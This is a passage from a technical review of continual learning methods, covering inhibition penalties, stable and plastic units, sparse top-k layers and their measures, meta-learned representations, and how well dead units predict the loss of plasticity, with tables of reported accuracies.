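Here $M$ is the number of inputs, and $i$ and $j$ are the positions of two units in the layer. The product of their outputs is zero unless both are active for the same input. If one outputs 3 and the other 1, the penalty pushes the weaker unit down three times as hard as the stronger one, so strong units tend to push the outputs of weak ones to zero.

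The factor with $\sigma$ limits inhibition to nearby units, because a difficult task may need several active units at once. In the experiments, $\sigma$ is a sixth of the layer's width, so two units a third of the layer apart inhibit each other only 14% as strongly as direct neighbours do.

The factor with $\alpha$ protects old tasks. Here $\alpha_i$ measures how sensitive the loss on earlier tasks was to changes in unit $i$. When a new task resembles an old one, its inputs activate the old task's units. Without the factor, those units would silence the others, and learning the new task would mean retraining the old units. With it, an important old unit only weakly inhibits its neighbours and is only weakly inhibited itself, so other units can become active and learn the new task.

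Aljundi and colleagues tested the parts separately. Memory aware synapses protected the weights in every version except joint training. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

| Penalty | Shuffled digits, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 55.1% |
| Inhibition across the whole layer | 95.8% | 55.3% |
| Inhibition between nearby units | 96.0% | 56.1% |
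| Whole layer, important units exempted | 95.9% | 61.0% |
| Nearby units, important units exempted | 95.8% | 63.3% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 97.3% | 71.0% |

On the shuffled digits, any form of inhibition helped, and exempting important units from it made no difference. Each new pixel order is a new kind of input, so it rarely activates the units used for earlier tasks. The photos in CIFAR-100 are much more alike, and inhibition barely helped there until the important units were exempt. Leaving units free is therefore not enough when tasks are similar, because the new task also has to use those units instead of the old ones.

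The full penalty also let layers of 64 units reach 93.9% accuracy on the shuffled digits, more than layers of 128 units reached without it. On a sequence of eight object-recognition datasets, the penalty raised accuracy by less, from 52.7% to 54.5%. Aljundi and colleagues switched off dropout, a common technique that silences random units during training, because it makes units duplicate each other's work and so leaves fewer of them free.

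### Stable and plastic units

NISPA (Gurbuz and Dovrolis, 2022) divides the units of each layer into stable ones, which hold old tasks, and plastic ones, which can still learn. The network starts with only 5–20% of the possible connections and keeps that number constant. It trains on each task in phases of a few epochs. After each phase, the method adds up every unit's output over the task's data and marks the smallest set of units that accounts for a given fraction of the layer's total. For example, if five units have totals of 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4, the first two are enough to reach 80%.

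The method then removes connections from plastic units to stable ones and grows the same number of random connections into plastic units, some of them from stable units. The required fraction starts at 100% and falls with each phase, so the task has to fit into fewer and fewer stable units. When validation accuracy falls more than a set margin below its best value, the method goes back to the previous phase, freezes the stable units' incoming weights and reinitializes the remaining connections. The margin was between 0.75 and 2.5 points in the main experiments and serves the same purpose as the margin in graceful forgetting.

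On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes, NISPA averaged 75.9% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for elastic weight consolidation in a network with ten times as many weights. Golkar and colleagues' method did no better than methods that protect weights, which Gurbuz and Dovrolis attribute to its freezing too many filters too early. In the original tests of Golkar and colleagues' method, the first task alone nearly filled the first two layers of a small convolutional network. NISPA selects its stable units gradually, while the network keeps training and can adjust.

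In another sequence, NISPA learned four tasks with digits and letters, then one with pictures of clothing. It did poorly on the clothing, which Gurbuz and Dovrolis explain by the lack of earlier knowledge to reuse. But the clothing task also came last, when the fewest plastic units were left, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A further test varied only how similar the tasks were. The network learned the digits and then a version with some of the pixels shuffled, and it needed more new stable units when more pixels were shuffled.

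Removing connections can create dead units. A colour image has three channels, so a first-layer filter has three incoming connections. If each has only a 10% chance of surviving, the filter has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of losing all three. *NISPA* therefore leaves the first layer of convolutional networks fully connected. If a plastic unit later loses all its outgoing connections, the method gives it a new outgoing connection at random.

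Like Golkar and colleagues' method, NISPA must be given the task at test time. A class-incremental version stores a few old examples and trains the output layer on them. It reached 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten stored images per class and 57% with 100. The same kind of network reached 80% when trained on all classes together.

### When the reserve runs out

When a network with frozen weights runs out of free units, old tasks keep their accuracy, but a new task has almost nothing to train. If each task has its own output layer, the new task can only learn to combine existing features in a new way. If all tasks share one output layer, nothing is left to train. In Golkar and colleagues' small convolutional network, a margin of 1% used up the free units after the fourth of six tasks, and accuracy on the remaining tasks fell sharply. A margin of 2% allowed a slightly larger loss of accuracy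 on each task, but the network kept some free units until the last task and did well on all six.

Accuracy may start to drop before the network is completely full. In the wider network, it was already dropping when the eighth task left less than 15% of the last hidden layer free. *Path-Coordinated Continual Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel-Justified Plasticity* (2025) puts the practical limit of its fixed-size network at about 80% frozen weights, although two other signs that the network was running out of capacity appeared at the same point.

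The methods above choose which units a task should keep mostly by how active the units are. A more recent method, described in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026), scores each filter by how much accuracy it adds, averaged over the orders in which filters could join the network. Suppose a network with two filters has 10% accuracy with neither, 50% with only the first, 30% with only the second and 80% with both. The first filter adds 40 points if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, so its value is 45. The second filter's value is 25. For each task, the method freezes the filters with the highest values, up to a fixed share of the network.

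Vahedifar and colleagues compared this method with three others on the full ImageNet, splitting its 1,000 classes into 10, 20 or 50 tasks, with the task known at test time. Winning SubNetworks also freezes a selected part of the network for each task, while SpaceNet trains a sparse part for each task and freezes its most important units.

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
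| Shapley values | 57.8% | 50.5% | 40.2% |
| Winning SubNetworks | 48.7% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| NISPA | 46.8% | 40.6% | 32.5% |
| SpaceNet | 37.2% | 30.8% | 23.1% |

The first two methods forgot nothing, yet their accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points when the number of tasks rose from 10 to 50. With 50 tasks the network chooses among only 20 classes instead of 100, which should be easier. The later tasks must have been harder to learn, either because they had less room in the network or because each had fewer images. The comparison may be unfair to NISPA, which lost 9 to 19 points on earlier tasks in these runs even though its design should largely prevent forgetting.

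On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Vahedifar and colleagues got 71.7% accuracy when each task could freeze 3% of the filters and 79.8% when it could freeze 50%. At 3%, ten tasks freeze at most 30% of the filters. At 50%, two tasks that shared no filters would fill the network, so most of the tasks must have reused filters from earlier ones. This reuse evidently did little harm when all the tasks came from the same dataset. On 20 tasks from a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy was nearly the same whether each task could freeze 10% of the filters, 50%, or a share in between.

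The method in *Avoiding Forgetting and Allowing Forward Transfer in Continual Learning via Sparse Networks* (Sokar, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy, 2021) saves capacity mainly by reusing units. For each new class, it finds the units that respond to it most strongly and connects their outputs to free units in the next layer. Lower layers can go without new connections. In the class-incremental setting, however, a network that reuses too much has trouble telling a new class from a similar old one.

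The other option is to add units. *NORACL* (2026) does so because protecting old weights gradually uses up the capacity of a fixed-size network, especially if the tasks have little in common. *Hybrid Method for Continual Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tousside, 2025) first deactivates filters that a task does not need, then finds which layers are full and enlarges only those. Adding units removes the capacity limit, but the network keeps growing. For a fixed-size network that fills up, Gurbuz and Dovrolis suggest unfreezing some stable units and leave this to future work.

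A network can also save room by remembering less of each task. Aljundi (2019) used memory aware synapses on the eight object-recognition datasets and protected only the weights that mattered for a single kind of flower instead of the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on that flower fell by only 2 points over the sequence, and the network reached 84% on the last task, compared with 69% when it protected everything.

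## Sparse for each input, spread across the layer

The methods in the last section reserve units for particular tasks. A top-k rule instead picks k units for each input, so whether a new task can use units that earlier tasks do not depends on how widely these choices spread across the layer.

### What k determines

Exactly k units are active for each input, so the firing rates $\rho_i$ of all $n$ units add up to k and their average is always k/n:

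$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i = k, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i = \frac{k}{n}.$$

In a layer of 1,000 units with k = 10, the average is 1%. That holds if every unit is active for 1% of the inputs, and also if ten units are active for all of them and the other 990 are dead. (If the rule also discards negative sums, fewer than k units may be active, and k/n is then an upper limit.)

The two layers differ in their overlap, the number of units that are active for both of two inputs. If the two inputs are picked independently, a unit with firing rate $\rho_i$ is active for both with probability $\rho_i^2$, so the average overlap is the sum of the squared firing rates. Since the rates add up to $k$, this sum is smallest when all $L$ live units have the same rate, $k/L$, which gives an average overlap of $k^2/L$. The table compares four ways of using the layer.

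| Which units are active | Dead units | Average overlap | Chance that two inputs share no unit | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 equally often | 0% | 0.1 | 90% | 78 bits |
| 100 units equally often | 90% | 1 | 33% | 44 bits |
| Five units always, the other 995 equally often | 0% | 5.03 | 0% | 43 bits |
| Always the same ten | 99% | 10 | 0% | 0 bits |

An input's code is the set of ten units that are active for it. A layer of 1,000 live units has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible codes, so specifying one takes about 78 bits. If only 100 units are live, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ codes, or 44 bits. If the same ten units are always active, there is only one code, and inputs differ only in how strongly they drive those ten.

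The third row has no dead units, yet its overlap is 50 times that of the first row and it has no more codes than a layer with 90% dead. It resembles the Sparse Distributed Memory network without the length rule, in which 13 greedy units won far more often than the rest. A low share of dead units is necessary for an even spread but does not guarantee one. The figures also assume that units are chosen at random, whereas similar inputs share more units than random choice would give, however many are live.

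### Three measures and where they mislead

Instance sparsity is the percentage of a layer's units that are active for one input, averaged over inputs. *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues, 2018) leaves dead units out of the total. Calculated that way, the layer in the first row scores 1%, the one in the second 10% and the one in the last 100%, though each activates ten of its 1,000 units per input. If the total includes dead units, all three score 1%. The layer with five always-on units scores 1% either way. An instance sparsity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of dead units and whether the total includes them.

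Overlap has a similar problem, which Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019) noticed while computing it in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to estimate how much reward each action would bring. An agent can forget even within one such task, because what it learns in one situation can overwrite its estimates for another. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton added different penalties to the loss to make the 256-unit last hidden layer sparser, ran each version 500 times, and then measured the layer on a grid of 10,000 situations.

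The table gives their results for Mountain Car, in which the agent drives a weak car up a hill. The agent lost one point on every step except those that reached the goal, so the total reward over 200,000 steps shows how many times it reached the goal. L1 penalties sum absolute values, and L2 penalties sum squares.

| Penalty | Live units | Overlap | Overlap divided by live units | Goals reached |
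|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 17.9 | 0.64 | 1,115 |
| L1 on the layer's outputs | 18 | 11.2 | 0.63 | 1,128 |
| L2 on the layer's outputs | 22 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 1,401 |
| L2 on the weights | 117 | 39.5 | 0.34 | 1,367 |
| L1 on the weights | 208 | 93.7 | 0.45 | 1,406 |
| Dropout | 164 | 85.8 | 0.53 | 1,030 |

The agent with no penalty had only 29 live units, and two situations shared about 18 of them on average. This overlap is smaller than that of the agent with an L2 penalty on its weights, but it is a larger fraction of the live units (0.64 compared with 0.34), so the agent with no penalty is less sparse relative to the units it uses. Because the average overlap is the sum of the squared firing rates, this fraction is the average squared firing rate of the live units. A value of 0.64 corresponds to units that are active about 80% of the time, and 0.34 to about 58%.

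The agent with the highest overlap reached the most goals, which is hard to explain if overlap measures the risk of forgetting. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton therefore used the ratio as their main measure of sparsity. But the ratio can also hide dead units. In Catcher, a game about catching falling objects, an L1 penalty on the outputs gave the lowest ratio, 0.15, but the layer had only 38 live units. The agent scored 10,666 points, compared with 11,658 without a penalty. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton suggested that the penalty had killed too many units and that methods should keep a layer sparse and its units alive, but they left testing this to future work.

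Keeping many units alive did not ensure a good score either. In Catcher, dropout left 243 of the 256 units alive but produced the lowest score, 9,566. The experiment was also not designed to separate the effect of sparsity from that of the number of live units. Each penalty was set to the strength that earned the most reward, and both factors varied together with everything else the penalty changed.

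Sparse activity also reduced the agents' need for stored experience. The agents kept past experience in a buffer and trained on random samples from it, which limits forgetting. Very small and very large buffers usually hurt these agents. In Mountain Car, the agent with no penalty reached the goal 973 times with a buffer of 1,000 steps, 1,115 times with 5,000 and 696 times with 80,000. With an L2 penalty on the outputs, the agent reached it 1,334, 1,401 and 1,437 times. With a buffer of only 100 steps, both did badly (143 and 531 goals), so agents with sparse activity still needed some stored experience.

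Very low overlap can also mean that the units respond to too few inputs. Liu and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.4 in a layer of 256 units with an L1 penalty on its outputs. Many of the units responded only to a tiny region of the agent's surroundings, and the agent learned poorly.

### A target for average activity

The penalty that Liu and colleagues recommend sets a target for each unit's average output. It treats the outputs of a ReLU unit over the data as if they followed an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. If the unit's average output is $\hat\beta$ and the target is $\beta$, the penalty is the distance between the two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence):

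$$\ln\frac{\hat\beta}{\beta} + \frac{\beta}{\hat\beta} - 1.$$

This is zero when the average is on target and positive when it is above or below. Liu and colleagues found that using it directly can leave units dead or concentrate the activity in a few units. They do not explain why, but the formula suggests two reasons.

The first is that the penalty cannot revive a dead unit, because the unit gets no gradient. This is true even though the penalty grows without limit as the unit's average output approaches zero, which should push the unit to become more active. The layer's output therefore depends entirely on the live units.

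Second, the penalty rises slowly above the target. Suppose the target is 0.1 and the average outputs of ten units must add up to 10. If each unit supplies 1, ten times the target, each has a penalty of about 1.4, for a total of about 14. If nine units stay on target and the tenth supplies the remaining 9.1, the total is only about 3.5, so overloading one unit gives a lower penalty than sharing the work.

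The penalty is much steeper below the target. A unit with an average output of 0.02 might respond strongly to 2% of the inputs and ignore the rest, as a unit in a sparse layer should. But the slope of the penalty there is −200, compared with 1.6 at an average of 0.5, so the penalty pushes this specialised unit up 125 times as hard as it pushes the busy one down. The specialised unit can reach the target only by responding more strongly or to more inputs.

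Liu and colleagues clip the penalty to remove this upward push. The clipped penalty is unchanged above the target and zero below it, so it doesn't discourage units from becoming more specialised. In their experiments, the unclipped penalty sometimes made a layer denser than no penalty at all, while the clipped one always made it sparser. In Puddle World, where an agent crosses a small area while avoiding puddles, the average overlap between five chosen situations was 54.0 units without a penalty, 71.4 with the unclipped penalty and 8.8 with the clipped one.

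Liu and colleagues trained these layers on a large batch of data, froze them, and let an agent learn only the output weights from its own experience. With the clipped penalty, the agent learned well in all four test problems. Without it, the agent learned nothing in Catcher. A top-k rule did not work consistently, and they report that it tended to leave dead units and cut off non-negligible outputs.

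Clipping does not revive units that are already dead, and the second problem remains because overloading one unit still incurs a lower penalty than sharing the load. When Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton used the clipped penalty while the whole network was learning, it left 21 live units in Mountain Car, fewer than the 29 without a penalty. In Catcher it made almost no difference (158 against 155).

### Training a layer to forget less

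Sparse activity is usually a means of reducing forgetting, but a network can also be trained directly to learn without forgetting. In *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, Javed and White (2019) split a network into lower layers that describe the input and upper layers that learn the tasks. They trained the lower layers through many rehearsals of continual learning. In each rehearsal, the upper layers learned from a short sequence of examples, one class after another, and the whole network's error afterward served as the training signal for the lower layers. The gradient of this error runs back through the learning steps, so the lower layers change in ways that help the upper layers learn quickly and forget little. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and its objective does not reward sparse activity.

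The data came from Omniglot, which contains 20 images of each of 1,623 handwritten characters. Javed and White used 963 characters for preparation and the others for testing. The lower layers, which produce 2,304 outputs per image, stayed frozen during the tests.

They compared this network with one trained in the ordinary way on the same 963 characters, and with two networks trained under the clipped penalty of Liu and colleagues. One used the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy. The other used a stronger penalty, chosen to match the sparsity of the meta-trained network. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two, assuming that the percentages count all units. The overlap shown is the smallest possible average, $k^2/L$, which a layer reaches only if it uses its live units equally often.

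| Training of the lower layers | Instance sparsity | Dead units | Active units per image | Smallest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | 3.8% | 0% | 88 | 3 |
| Penalty, matched sparsity | 4.9% | 14% | 113 | 6 |
| Penalty, best accuracy | 15% | 0.7% | 346 | 52 |
| Ordinary training | 38% | 3% | 876 | 343 |

Javed and White argue that an ideal layer uses few units for each input but uses every unit for some input, since a dead unit contributes nothing. The meta-trained network came closest to this ideal. The penalised network was about as sparse, but partly because it never used some of its units.

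If none of the matched network's units had been dead, its smallest possible overlap would have been 5.5 instead of 6.4, still above the meta-trained network's 3.3. Most of the gap between the two networks' minimums therefore comes from the matched network activating more units per image. The actual overlaps could be much higher, depending on how evenly each network used its live units, which the table does not show.

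The network with the meta-trained representation also forgot less. After learning 50 new characters one after another, it recognised 65% of test images, compared with 75% when it saw the same training images in random order. With ordinary training of the lower layers, the figures were 21% and 54%. Learning in sequence lowered accuracy by about 10 points with meta-training and about 33 with ordinary training.

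The sparse, evenly used representation may not be the reason for this, because the meta-trained network also differed from the others in everything its lower layers had learned. Comparing the penalised networks doesn't isolate the cause either. The most accurate one had nearly all its units alive and activated three times as many per image as the stricter one, so either difference could explain why it did better. The best penalised network also did worse than the meta-trained one when the images came in random order, which suggests that its features were poorer to begin with.

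*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) provides a counterexample to the idea that sparser is always better. Its method, ANML, trains two networks side by side. One processes the image, and the other produces a number between 0 and 1 for each output of the first network's last representation layer. ANML multiplies each output by its number, which lets the second network turn units down depending on the image and also limits which weights change. The meta-learning objective is essentially the one Javed and White used.

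Before this gating, about 53% of the units in the layer were active for an image. Gating reduced this to 5.9%, compared with 3.9% in Javed and White's network on the same images. Neither network had any dead units. Although ANML was less sparse, it recognised 63.8% of test images after learning 600 characters in sequence, while Javed and White's network recognised 18.2%. Compared with training on the same images in random order, ANML lost 10% of its accuracy and Javed and White's network lost 70%.

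The two networks had the same share of dead units and ANML had more active units, so neither measure can explain the result. Which units were active for which characters seems to have mattered more. Beaulieu and colleagues checked this by labelling each image according to the images that produced the most similar activity in the layer. This gave the right character 57% of the time before gating and 81% after it, although the network had not yet trained on any of these characters. The gating had evidently learned to give different characters different sets of active units.

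Part of ANML's advantage, however, came from training fewer weights during the test. It trained about two million, while the network of Javed and White trained about three million. When Beaulieu and colleagues trained only the last layer of Javed and White's network, about one million weights, its accuracy rose from 18.2% to 44.2%. This closed more than half of the gap without changing the sparse layer.

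### What sparse activity costs

A small k can lower accuracy even when activity is spread evenly across the layer. When Bricken and colleagues varied k in their Sparse Distributed Memory network with 1,000 units, a smaller k raised final accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 but lowered pre-training accuracy on ImageNet32. Pre-training accuracy rose slightly again when k fell below 8, which they could not explain.

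The best k depended on the layer's width and the data. With 10,000 units, k = 5 gave the best result on Split CIFAR-10 and higher pre-training accuracy than any other k up to 50. Setting k = 1 gave the second-best accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 but the worst in pre-training.

Some of the loss in single-task accuracy has other causes. When the layer trained on fixed image features, it did worse than an ordinary ReLU network even at large k. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the layer's lack of bias terms and its unit-length weights and inputs, which keep the units close to the data instead of letting them move to wherever classification works best.

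Sparse layers may also need much longer training, because with only k units active, each image trains a small part of the network. When the network learned directly from pixels with k = 1, it had not finished learning a pair of classes after 2,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy over all ten classes was about 10%, while other networks had reached 20%, the maximum after learning two of the ten classes. Xue and colleagues, using the same kind of network, found that 200 passes per task were too few for several tasks but 2,000 were enough.

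This may be why a smaller k does not always give a better final score, even in continual learning. In Xue and colleagues' results for the original network with 1,000 units, lowering k from 10 to 1 improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 53% to 69% on MNIST, but lowered it from 29% to 25% on CIFAR-100, which had 50 tasks. The final score combines how well the network learned each task with how much it kept, and a small k helps only with keeping what was learned.

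Bricken and colleagues suggest making layers wider instead of making k smaller. Their argument is mainly about computation. The layer still has to compute the input sums of all its units, which hardware can do in parallel, but only the k winners produce outputs and get gradients. They did not test whether this resolves the conflict, and k = 2,500 in a layer of 10,000 units still hurt accuracy on ImageNet32, which shows that resolving it can take a very wide layer.

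How wide the layer must be depends on whether the number or the fraction of shared active units should stay constant. In an evenly used layer of n units with k active for each input, two unrelated inputs share $k^2/n$ units on average. Raising k from 10 to 100 in a layer of 1,000 units raises this overlap from 0.1 to 10 units. Bringing it back to 0.1 takes 100,000 units, while keeping the shared fraction at its original 1% takes only 10,000. Which measure matters more for forgetting probably depends on how much a single shared unit contributes to the output, and that contribution shrinks as k grows.

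Xue and colleagues instead accept some sharing and control it with their extra loss. But sharing units probably accounts for only a small part of their 10-point gain on Split CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 79.0% when the part of the loss that acts on the hidden units had 90% of the weight, and 81.7% when the part that acts on the outputs did. Choosing 1,000 units to share instead of 200 made no difference.

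The gain on CIFAR-100 is also hard to judge. Xue and colleagues report that their method raised accuracy from 32% to 43% with 10,000 units, but Bricken and colleagues had already reported 43% for the original network without it. Xue and colleagues trained for 2,000 passes per task, while Bricken and colleagues trained for 500, and the longer training may have made the baseline forget more.

### The case for firing half the time

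The argument for sparse activity is that it protects what a network has learned, but an argument about the network's ability to learn leads to a very different firing rate. Robine and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network computes the same linear function for all inputs that switch on the same units. To treat two inputs differently in more than a linear way, the network has to give them different on/off patterns. The more patterns it uses, the more varied the functions it can learn.

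A single unit contributes most to this variety if it is on for half of the inputs. The measure is the entropy of its on/off state, in bits, for a firing rate $\rho$:

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The on/off state of a unit that is active for 50% of inputs has an entropy of 1 bit. At 1% the entropy is 0.08 bits, because guessing that the unit is off is nearly always correct. The table compares firing rates in a layer of 1,000 units that are all active equally often.

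| Firing rate | Bits per unit | Most that 1,000 units can carry | Units two unrelated inputs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 81 bits | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 469 bits | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 bits | 250 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 469 bits | 810 |

The 81 bits in the first row are close to the 78 bits from counting codes. The count is slightly lower because a top-k rule allows only patterns with exactly ten active units. Units that are almost always on are also a problem, as the last row shows, because they carry no more information than units active 10% of the time and overlap far more.

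These totals are upper limits, because a layer carries less information when its units duplicate each other. For example, 1,000 identical units that fire half the time carry only 1 bit in total. Robine and colleagues maximise the sum over single units because the true total is hard to compute. They report that duplication stayed limited in their networks, so the number of patterns in use grew along with the sum.

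A shortage of patterns probably does not explain why sparse activity hurt performance in the networks above. Sixteen bits are enough to give each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 its own pattern, and an evenly used layer with k = 10 has 78 bits. A more likely cause is that only ten numbers reach the output layer for each image, but none of these experiments separates the two explanations. A shortage of patterns is more likely to matter in a layer with many dead units, where the number of possible patterns can fall much further.

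A low average entropy can mean that units have specialised, but it can also mean that the same few units are always active. Xue and colleagues interpret it as specialisation, and report that their method lowered it from 0.99 to 0.003. Yet a layer in which the same ten units are active for every input has an average entropy of exactly zero, since each unit is either always on or always off. The 0.99 also cannot be right for their formula. With k = 10 and 10,000 units, the average is at most 0.011 bits, reached when all units are active equally often. The 0.99 does match the value Bricken and colleagues reported for a different quantity, the entropy of the classes that activate a unit, so 0.99 and 0.003 may be measurements of different quantities. Taken at face value, 0.003 would mean that the layer used its units unevenly.

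The two arguments conflict because they apply to different goals. With firing rates of 50%, each input trains half the layer, and half of those units also respond to the next unrelated input. This overlap is harmless if the network only has to do well on current data, as in the tests Robine and colleagues used (Continual ImageNet and the version of CIFAR-100 that keeps the old classes in training). Bricken and colleagues withheld the old data, and in that setting a firing rate of 1% or less helps. A network that has to keep old knowledge and go on learning may do best at a rate in between, and the sweep over k suggests that the best rate depends on the layer's width and the data.

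## How well dead units predict a loss of the ability to learn

Silent units often become more common as a network loses plasticity. The simplest explanation, that each dead unit leaves the network with fewer units that can learn, fits some networks well, but others lose plasticity while most of their units are alive.

### Where the claim came from

Sokar and colleagues tracked dormant units in agents that learned Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that trains a network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The training targets keep changing because they depend partly on the network's own earlier estimates. The share of dormant units rose steadily during training.

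Two comparisons suggest that moving targets are the main reason dormant units accumulate. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant units fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the labels were shuffled now and then, with a jump at each shuffle. Agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games still accumulated dormant units, but the number fell when the targets were fixed too.

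Sokar and colleagues tested whether dormant units hurt learning by taking an agent's network that had many dormant units and training it to copy the outputs of a well-performing agent. A fresh network improved throughout this training, while the old one got worse and kept gaining dormant units. However, the two networks differed in all their weights, so this comparison can't show that the dormant units were responsible.

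Another of their results suggests that a shortage of live units was not the whole problem. Making the layers two or four times as wide left the share of dormant units about the same, so the number of live units roughly doubled or quadrupled, but the scores improved slightly at most. If the agents had simply run out of live units, the extra ones should have helped a lot. (Norton's Breakout agents did not clearly score higher with more live units either.) However, resetting the dormant units did raise the scores, while resetting random units made them collapse.

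Dohare and colleagues studied much longer task sequences. In one of them, a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units learned 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels in a different order. The network saw each of a version's 60,000 images once, and its accuracy was the share it classified correctly during this training. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. At the start of each task, the researchers counted a unit as dead if it was silent on all of 2,000 randomly chosen images. At a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of units were dead after 800 tasks.

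They saw a similar pattern in a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and most of the network's units became dormant. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt, although its environment had not changed.

The digit networks developed larger weights as well as more dead units. The effective rank of their layers also fell, which means that the units' outputs became more redundant. Dohare and colleagues then repeated the digit experiment with several common training methods.

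| Training method | Dead units | Ability to learn new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | share kept rising | fell steadily |
| Adam | rose early to about 60% | fell drastically |
| Normalising each layer's outputs | fewer than plain SGD at first, more later | better than plain SGD at first, worse later |
| Continual backpropagation (resets little-used units) | almost none | did not fall |
| Shrink and Perturb (shrinks all weights and adds noise) | fewer than plain SGD, but still many | hardly fell |
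| L2 penalty on the weights | share kept rising | fell less than plain SGD |
| Dropout | about the same as plain SGD | fell more than plain SGD |

All but the last two of the six rows fit the claim that dead units cause the loss of the ability to learn. Dropout left all three measures about where plain SGD left them but made the loss of ability worse, so something that none of the three captures must have been involved. The L2 penalty kept the weights small and helped the network keep learning, although units went on dying. Even the rows that fit the claim don't isolate the effect of dead units, because continual backpropagation also kept the weights from growing and the effective rank from falling.

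The size of the effect is also hard to explain by lost units alone. With 25% of its units dead, a layer of 2,000 still has 1,500 live ones. Training a fresh network with 1,500 units per layer would show how much of the decline comes from having fewer units, but Dohare and colleagues did not test this.

### A correlation across activation functions

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) gives the clearest numerical evidence that dead units predict a loss of the ability to learn. Lillo and Cheney trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes each, and varied the activation function. They tested ReLU, leaky ReLU and smooth functions such as GeLU, whose slope changes gradually with the input sum, and summarised each function by its average slope for negative inputs.

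When this slope was close to zero, about 45% of the units were inactive. Across all the settings, the correlation between the share of dead units and final accuracy was −0.51, so a straight line through the data explains about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. The relationship looks stronger at the extremes. Settings with less than about 8% dead units reached 27–33% accuracy, and those with more than 25% dead reached 20% or less. The size of the gradients predicted accuracy far less well, with a correlation of −0.11, or about 1% of the variation explained.

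Accuracy also fell when very few units were dead. Functions with a constant slope for negative inputs did best when that slope was between 0.6 and 0.9, and worse above that. Lillo and Cheney attribute this to sharp spikes in the curvature of the loss, which make training unstable. A simpler reason may also be that leaky ReLU with a slope of 1 passes every sum on unchanged, so the unit is linear. These failures are hard to reconcile with the finding that accuracy was consistently high when fewer than 8% of units were dead, unless accuracy stayed within the 27–33% range.

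Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence about plasticity. It measured average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, which combines learning with forgetting, even though the network also trained on up to 10,000 stored images to limit forgetting. The definition of "dead" also differed between families of activation functions. A ReLU unit counted as dead if its output was near zero, a tanh unit if its output was near −1 or 1, where the function levels off, and a leaky ReLU unit if its output was low compared with the rest of the batch.

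A second experiment by Lillo and Cheney shows more directly that accuracy can recover even when silent units do not. Every ten epochs, they applied a shock by multiplying all the input sums by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch, which pushed many units into the flat parts of their activation functions. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which are flat at both ends, failed to free those units in about half the runs. In 99% of all cases, however, accuracy on the current task recovered to 95% of its earlier level. After the strongest shock, the sigmoid and tanh networks always recovered their accuracy, and did so fastest. Networks using functions with a constant slope for negative inputs were best at freeing units but took longest to recover their accuracy.

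Todorov and colleagues found that pruned agents had fewer dormant units and often performed better. They also treat dormancy as an indicator and do not claim that it caused the difference.

### Losing plasticity with the units alive

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured plasticity by copying an agent's network at various points in training, giving the copy 2,000 steps to learn a random new function, and comparing the remaining error with what the network could achieve at the start of training. They checked whether the number of dead units, the size of the weights or the rank of the features accounted for the loss of plasticity. None did in every case, and plasticity often fell when no units were stuck in the flat part of their activation function.

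They found better evidence for a change in the loss surface. They trained one network by gradient descent on a changing objective and gave another random weight changes of the same size at each step. The trained network ended up with a more sharply curved loss surface, and its gradients for different inputs conflicted more. So moving away from its starting weights did not by itself explain why the trained network became harder to train further.

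Activation functions that rule out exact death do not prevent plasticity loss either. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and repeatedly changed some of the labels. Networks with leaky ReLU lost plasticity much as networks with ReLU did, only slightly more smoothly. How abruptly the labels changed mattered more. For the same total number of changes, changing 1% of the labels at a time did almost no harm, while changing more at once caused a faster decline. Dohare and colleagues also found that networks lost plasticity on a slowly changing regression problem with all six activation functions they tried, including leaky ReLU.

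The usual account also fails for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside a network to a fixed size. Nakatsuka and Kubo traced unit deaths to falling input sums, but could not explain why their normalised networks lost plasticity. A network with layer normalisation lost 10.5 points on the shuffled digits, and 10.7 when they blocked every way the sums could fall. Networks with batch normalisation lost 11.0 and 9.3 points on two task sequences. Fixing the learned shift in these layers at zero, so that it could not lower the sums, made the losses slightly worse.

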